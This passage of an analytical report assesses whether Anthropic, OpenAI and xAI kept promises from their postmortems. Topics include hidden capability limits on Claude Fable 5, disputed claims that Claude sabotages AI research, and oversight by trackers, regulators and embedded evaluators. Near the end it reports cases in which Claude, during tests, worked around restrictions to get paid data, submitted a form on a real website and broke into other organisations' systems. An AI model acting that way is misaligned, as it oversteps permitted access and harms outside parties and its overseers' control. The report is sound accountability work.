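| Explain product decisions on the X account @ClaudeDevs and share the same updates on GitHub | The posts themselves |

Anthropic's promise that "a larger share" of staff would use the same version as customers is useful, because employees had been using a version meant for testing new features and so learned little about what customers were getting. But the postmortem gives neither the old share nor the new one, so the promise could mean an increase from 10 to 12 percent.

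A soak period using the same evaluations would not have exposed the problem with the brevity instruction, since Anthropic had already tested the instruction internally for weeks without seeing one. Broader evaluations found the problem. A gradual rollout, however, might have exposed the memory-clearing bug by letting engineers compare users with and without the change.

Anthropic's clearest follow-through was with its X account, @ClaudeDevs. In June 2026 it used the account to explain its reversal on hidden limits at some length, and it described the tradeoff behind its original decision. But it explained this only after an outcry, and one explanation doesn't show that it routinely explains its decisions.

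There is less evidence about Code Review. When engineers had the tool re-examine the memory-clearing change, Opus 4.7 found the bug if it could also see the other relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic said it was adding support for extra repositories. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported in October that Claude writes roughly 90 percent of Claude Code and that one proposed change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. It also mentioned a control that the team said it didn't yet have. Anthropic clearly takes code review seriously, but the memory-clearing bug had already passed several human and automated reviews, and the number of rounds doesn't show whether reviewers can see enough of the surrounding code to catch a bug like it.

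Anthropic was still editing the postmortem's web page in October, but its contents list ends with "Going forward", as it probably did in April. Anthropic could easily add a short progress report after that section to tell customers which promises it has kept.

A changelog can show that Anthropic altered a prompt without showing whether anyone evaluated the new version first. A change can also still do harm after it is announced. In April, company executives answered early complaints by saying they had already announced two of the changes in the public changelog. Status pages cover only the incidents a company has acknowledged.

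Independent trackers, which give a model the same tasks every day, don't depend on the company's word, but their small samples limit what they can detect. A tracker that ran 50 separate tasks a day could reliably detect only a drop of about 25 points from one day to the next. To detect a three-point drop, it would have to compare about 58 days of results before the change with 58 days after it. Anthropic reversed all three of its spring 2026 changes in less time than that. Repeating the same tasks would help, as would choosing tasks that resemble long Claude Code sessions.

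Complaints will therefore remain an important early warning, but they need checking. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had found the brevity instructions still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases the user quoted include "short and concise" and "don't narrate deliberation", neither of which is in the instruction Anthropic published. The user may have found different lines with a similar purpose. The user's workaround reportedly improved Claude's output, but that doesn't prove the withdrawn lines were still there.

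### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic wrote "We never intentionally degrade our models" in the April postmortem to answer a popular suspicion that it was saving computing power at users' expense. It had made similar statements in September 2025. In that month's postmortem, it denied reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. On its status page, it made a broader denial, ruling out intentional degradation from demand "or other factors".

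On 9 June 2026, less than seven weeks after the April postmortem, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would give weaker help with building advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage, which named work on training pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic was worried that recent models could speed up their own development.

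Under Fable 5's other restrictions, on hacking and biology, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering, but the limits on AI development came with no notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, listed the methods in the system card: altering the user's prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity) and lightly retraining part of the model. A programmer could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the best Fable could produce.

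*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. That would have made them very hard to detect with general quality tests. If the limits halved the success rate on those requests, a tester comparing average scores would need about 174 million tasks per version to detect the difference. Researchers working on AI training might have become suspicious sooner, but they had no unrestricted copy of Fable 5 for comparison. Outsiders learned of the limits quickly because Anthropic had disclosed them.

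Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic gave way the next day and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

Willison (2026) reproduced the fuller explanation from @ClaudeDevs in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests, which let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic also said that, starting that week, flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8 and users would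 see this every time.

Secrecy has some justification against a rival who is trying to find the limits of a safeguard, but Anthropic had already disclosed to every rival in the system card that the safeguard existed. Secrecy was most likely to mislead ordinary developers whose requests Anthropic had flagged by mistake, since they had no reason to read many pages about frontier AI research. They would have switched to another tool after a refusal, but a weakened answer could have ended up in their code.

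### Whether Anthropic intentionally degraded its models

Anthropic could argue that its April statement meant only that it doesn't secretly lower quality to save money or computing power, since the statement came in an account of accidental faults. The narrow September wording about demand, time of day and server load supports this reading, and the Fable limits don't contradict that wording. Anthropic could also describe the limits as a safeguard against dangerous uses, much like refusing to help with a weapon.

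But the April sentence has no such exceptions, and the wording on the status page explicitly covered other factors. The comparison with a refusal is also weak, because a user can see a refusal. Intentionally giving a worse answer while appearing to try is close to what most people would mean by degrading a model.

The April postmortem makes a narrow reading harder to defend. It describes how Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, knowing this would make it slightly less capable. That is consistent with "never" only if the company was distinguishing the model from the product around it, which users could adjust. That distinction doesn't excuse the limits on Fable 5 either, because steering vectors and retraining act on the model itself, and users had no setting to switch them off.

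虎嗅网's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic openly limits the AI development abilities of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, to the level of Opus 5.5. A strict reader could still call this intentional degradation, but because the limit is disclosed, users who check aren't deceived and can choose another model if they need more.

The June episode made later accusations easier to believe. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a developer who had worked for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (MadRobot, 2026) reported that another developer compared two image models trained on his own work, and that the one built with Claude took 24,000 training steps while the one built with Google's Gemini took 4,000. Anthropic's Edwin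 Arbus replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", but acknowledged that hiding the Fable limits for two days in June had been a mistake. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic says the current limits are disclosed caps, set in training, on a narrow set of skills.

One pair of image models is weak evidence of sabotage, because coding agents make different choices and mistakes on every attempt. Some critics had also questioned Claude until it confessed, but a model may falsely confess under pressure. After Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the claim, the apparent gap shrank to 7 percent and was no longer statistically significant, according to 虎嗅网. That result doesn't rule out a small effect, but it leaves the accusation unproven. Users were right in 2025 and in spring 2026 that something was wrong with Claude,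 but even then their explanations were often mistaken.

### Verdicts

**As of April 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its 2025 promises of more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on production systems and faster debugging tools.** Anthropic said it had already built some of the evaluations, and its quick check of the API in 2026 suggests it could monitor its servers better than before. Dated results from the production tests would be much stronger evidence. The faults in Claude Code lay outside the systems Anthropic had promised to evaluate, so they don't show that it broke these promises.

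**As of October 2026, it isn't possible to tell whether Anthropic kept its promises to evaluate every prompt change, use soak periods and gradual rollouts, and move more staff to the public version of Claude Code.** Anthropic didn't promise to publish evidence that it had done any of these things. Proof that it skipped the evaluations for even one prompt change would show that it broke the first promise.

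**The same conclusion applies to Anthropic's promise to improve Code Review and release the improved version to customers.** The account of the team's review process in October doesn't show whether customers received support for extra repositories.

**As of June 2026, Anthropic was at least partly keeping its promise to explain product decisions publicly.** It explained the Fable 5 reversal in detail on @ClaudeDevs, but one case doesn't show that it regularly used the account or the GitHub threads.

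**Anthropic did not keep to its April 2026 statement that it never intentionally degrades its models.** In June, it released Fable 5 with hidden limits. The statement described Anthropic's conduct rather than promising a fix, but users had good reason to rely on it. The evidence is unusually strong because it comes from Anthropic's own system card.

**Based on evidence up to November 2026, Anthropic kept its promise to make those limits visible.** This verdict relies largely on the company's statement that the limits were hidden for two days. It would be wrong if a reproducible test showed that Fable 5 weakened its answers without a notice after those two days.

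## Who checks whether such promises are kept

None of the best-known organisations that monitor AI companies tracks each postmortem promise until the company keeps it. Incident databases record failures, and safety indexes grade a company's general conduct. Regulators can act against some false statements, but the newer AI laws cover few of the promises companies make in blog posts. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could check what the public can't see, but most of their announced work concerns other risks.

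### Databases, indexes and watchdogs

None of the well-known trackers is meant to check whether AI companies keep the promises in their postmortems, though a small register that does so may exist. Such a register would record each promise in the company's own words, note any deadline, and report periodically whether the company had acted.

| Tracker | What it records | Updates | Does it revisit old promises? |
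|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near-harms involving AI, from news reports and public submissions | As editors accept reports | Editors can add later reports to an old incident, but don't grade promised fixes |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents and hazards that software finds in the news | Continually | No |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Experts' grades for companies' safety practices | Three editions from December 2024 to December 2025 | It repeats many of its questions, but few concern postmortems |
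| AI Lab Watch | Scores for companies' safety practices, and a list of their safety commitments | No fixed schedule | Not systematically |
| The Midas Project | Changes to companies' safety policies, and progress on some formal pledges | As changes appear | It follows some pledges, but not postmortems as a group |

The two incident databases can help establish that a failure has recurred, because a reader can look up earlier failures of the same product. They are much less useful for finding out whether a company acted on its promise, because both rely heavily on news reports, and a company that quietly keeps or drops a promise rarely makes the news.

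An index that repeats the same question in every edition can catch a lapse, but not until the next edition. The institute credited xAI for publishing Grok's system prompts, and that credit was out of date almost at once. The Midas Project's method works best for written policies, since anyone can compare two versions of a document. It wouldn't reveal that a company had stopped holding the reviews its policy describes.

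### The White House commitments study

The most thorough check of AI companies' promises covers their voluntary commitments to the White House, not the promises in their postmortems. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments, on subjects such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies.

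The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

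| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 23% |

The highest average is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed most of the indicators for such models automatically. The eight that made them averaged 83.9 percent. The lowest average is uncertain because Wang and colleagues give it as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The gap matches the difference between giving Palantir no points and giving it full marks.

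A zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence that a company had kept its word, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might, for example, do good work on security but say little about it.

The scoring also took a lot of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6 percent of the combinations. About half of the final scores were positive, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording such as "protecting children". They gave Meta a point on that indicator for its work with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

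The study also does not show that the commitments changed anything, since it has no scores from before 2023. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have strong commercial reasons to advertise anyway.

### What the method would do to postmortem promises

Applied without changes, the study's method would treat some postmortem promises too harshly and others too generously.

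| Promise | Likely score from the company's own documents | Verdict on all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would test for sycophancy | 1 | Kept |
| xAI would publish Grok's system prompts | 1 | Kept and then lapsed |
| X would stop the Grok account putting real people in revealing clothing | 1, if X's announcement counts as evidence | Kept in part |
| xAI would set up a 24/7 monitoring team | 0 | Cannot be determined |

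Scoring companies only on their own documents treats them all alike and lets each one raise its score by publishing more. But it would exclude Reuters' tests of Grok and users' reports of missing release notes, which provided some of the best evidence on whether companies had done what they said.

A fairer version would separate "no evidence" from "evidence of failure", accept outside tests, and repeat the scoring to detect lapses. It should keep the word-for-word indicators, the two independent scorers and the published reason for every score. Postmortem promises would be easier to score in one respect, because each comes from a single company describing its own product, while the White House asked much the same of firms with very different businesses.

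Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies publish a progress report six months after making a commitment. For OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem, that report would have been due in November 2025. There, OpenAI could have told users in two sentences whether it had run an alpha phase and what result would block a launch. The researchers praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. A company could add its postmortem promises to such a page with little effort.

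### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power over promises in blog posts. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the agency treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, even if it doesn't appear in a contract or an advertisement. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

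A postmortem promise can therefore be covered, but its wording matters. A company that falsely says it has built a safeguard faces much more legal risk than one that says it "plans" to build it and then changes its mind. For a promise about the future, the FTC would usually need evidence that the company never meant to fulfill it or continued to imply that it had been fulfilled.

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents and safeguards as part of an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands could produce the internal records that outsiders lack, but the FTC doesn't have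 to publish what it receives, and an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, is stricter but much narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law defines catastrophic risk as events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover promises about flattery, release notes or bikini pictures. But if a company moved a promise from its blog into its safety framework, the state could hold the company to it.

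The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. A prompt change that made Claude Code worse at programming would not normally qualify. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. These rules provide real follow-up, but the reports are confidential, and the duty covers the incident itself, not what the company has said about it publicly.

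Lawsuits can uncover more about a company than any of these rules. In discovery, the stage before a US trial when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, a plaintiff could ask for test results or staff rotas. The court doesn't need to treat the blog post as a contract, so long as the records bear on the claim. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs. Someone harmed after a company promised a safeguard therefore has a stronger reason to ask whether it existed than someone harmed before. Courts often keep the documents confidential, though, and many cases settle before the public sees them.

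### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct check, pledging to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, partly so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI that month, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

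Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had Anthropic equipment and office space. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

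OpenAI announced four evaluators in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Its conclusions, without a veto but with some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own training or controls (six people, four months) | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
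| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly its monitoring | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected internal tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (six weeks) | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

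Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to checking the promises in OpenAI's postmortem. Its staff might be able to confirm that OpenAI tests models for sycophancy before release. But they may not see how managers decide whether a bad score should stop a launch, which matters more.

OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says the access Transluce has "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements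 and that it expects to deepen them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

The restrictions on employee interviews matter a great deal for postmortem promises. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a failed test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so a reader would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

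METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can add even under such limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

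When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it also published an updated review based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and said it would review the report again if the public version differed in ways that mattered. Anyone checking postmortem promises would likewise need to go back and see whether the company made the changes it promised.

The public still has to trust METR. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, and Anthropic's White (2026) replied on 4 December that the company could not hand over the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's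 work".

Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which could also withdraw its access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access. This dependence matters more when METR judges how serious a risk is than it would if METR were checking a simple fact, such as whether a test had taken place.

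### A promise that only insiders can check

Such an evaluator could help to verify a promise Anthropic made in October 2026. The company decided to turn off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real harm.

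Outsiders have almost no way to check whether Anthropic is keeping to the suspension. If Claude visits a website during a test, the site's owner may see only an ordinary visitor. The suspension also has no end date, so the public won't know when it ends unless Anthropic announces it.

Even Anthropic's staff might misjudge whether the company has kept its promises. In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed some transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration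 mistake had connected it to the internet.

An instruction to switch off internet access is weak evidence that access is off. An evaluator could get stronger evidence by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environments. If 1 percent of them were still connected, an evaluator who checked 50 at random would miss the problem about 60 percent of the time, and would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Automatic checks of every environment, with logs that METR could inspect, would be better still. Until someone publishes such a check, the verdict on Anthropic's promise is "cannot be determined".

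### How air accident investigators follow up

Aviation has had a public register of safety recommendations for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends recommendations to regulators, airlines and manufacturers. It then tracks each recommendation, grades the response and publishes the status. Its main grades would fit several of the AI companies' promises fairly well.

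| NTSB status | An AI promise that might receive it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | A new promise on which the company has not yet reported |
| Open, acceptable response | A safeguard that the company is building on a reasonable schedule |
| Open, unacceptable response | xAI's prompt repository after ten months without an update |
| Closed, acceptable action | OpenAI's release of parental controls |
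| Closed, unacceptable action or no response received | xAI's new checks on prompt changes, if it never answered the senators who asked about them |

The board has other grades for recipients who solve the problem differently or do more than it asked. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of them. It can't force anyone to comply. The US transportation secretary must answer its recommendations within 90 days, but most other recipients don't have to, so the board relies heavily on the embarrassment of a bad public grade.

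Of the board's practices, its treatment of silence would make the biggest difference if applied to AI companies. If a recipient doesn't reply, the board can eventually record that as unacceptable. This is fair because the board has made a specific request and allowed time for an answer.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. The NTSB writes its recommendations after an investigation in which it can demand evidence, whereas an AI company investigates itself and decides what to promise. A register that graded only those promises would reward companies for promising little. An airline crash is also hard to hide, but a chatbot can get worse for weeks before anyone outside the company can prove it.

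The grade "Closed" suits a fix that engineers make once, such as installing a new cockpit alarm, but not a continuing promise, such as evaluating every change to a prompt. A register would have to keep entries for continuing promises open and show the date of the last check.
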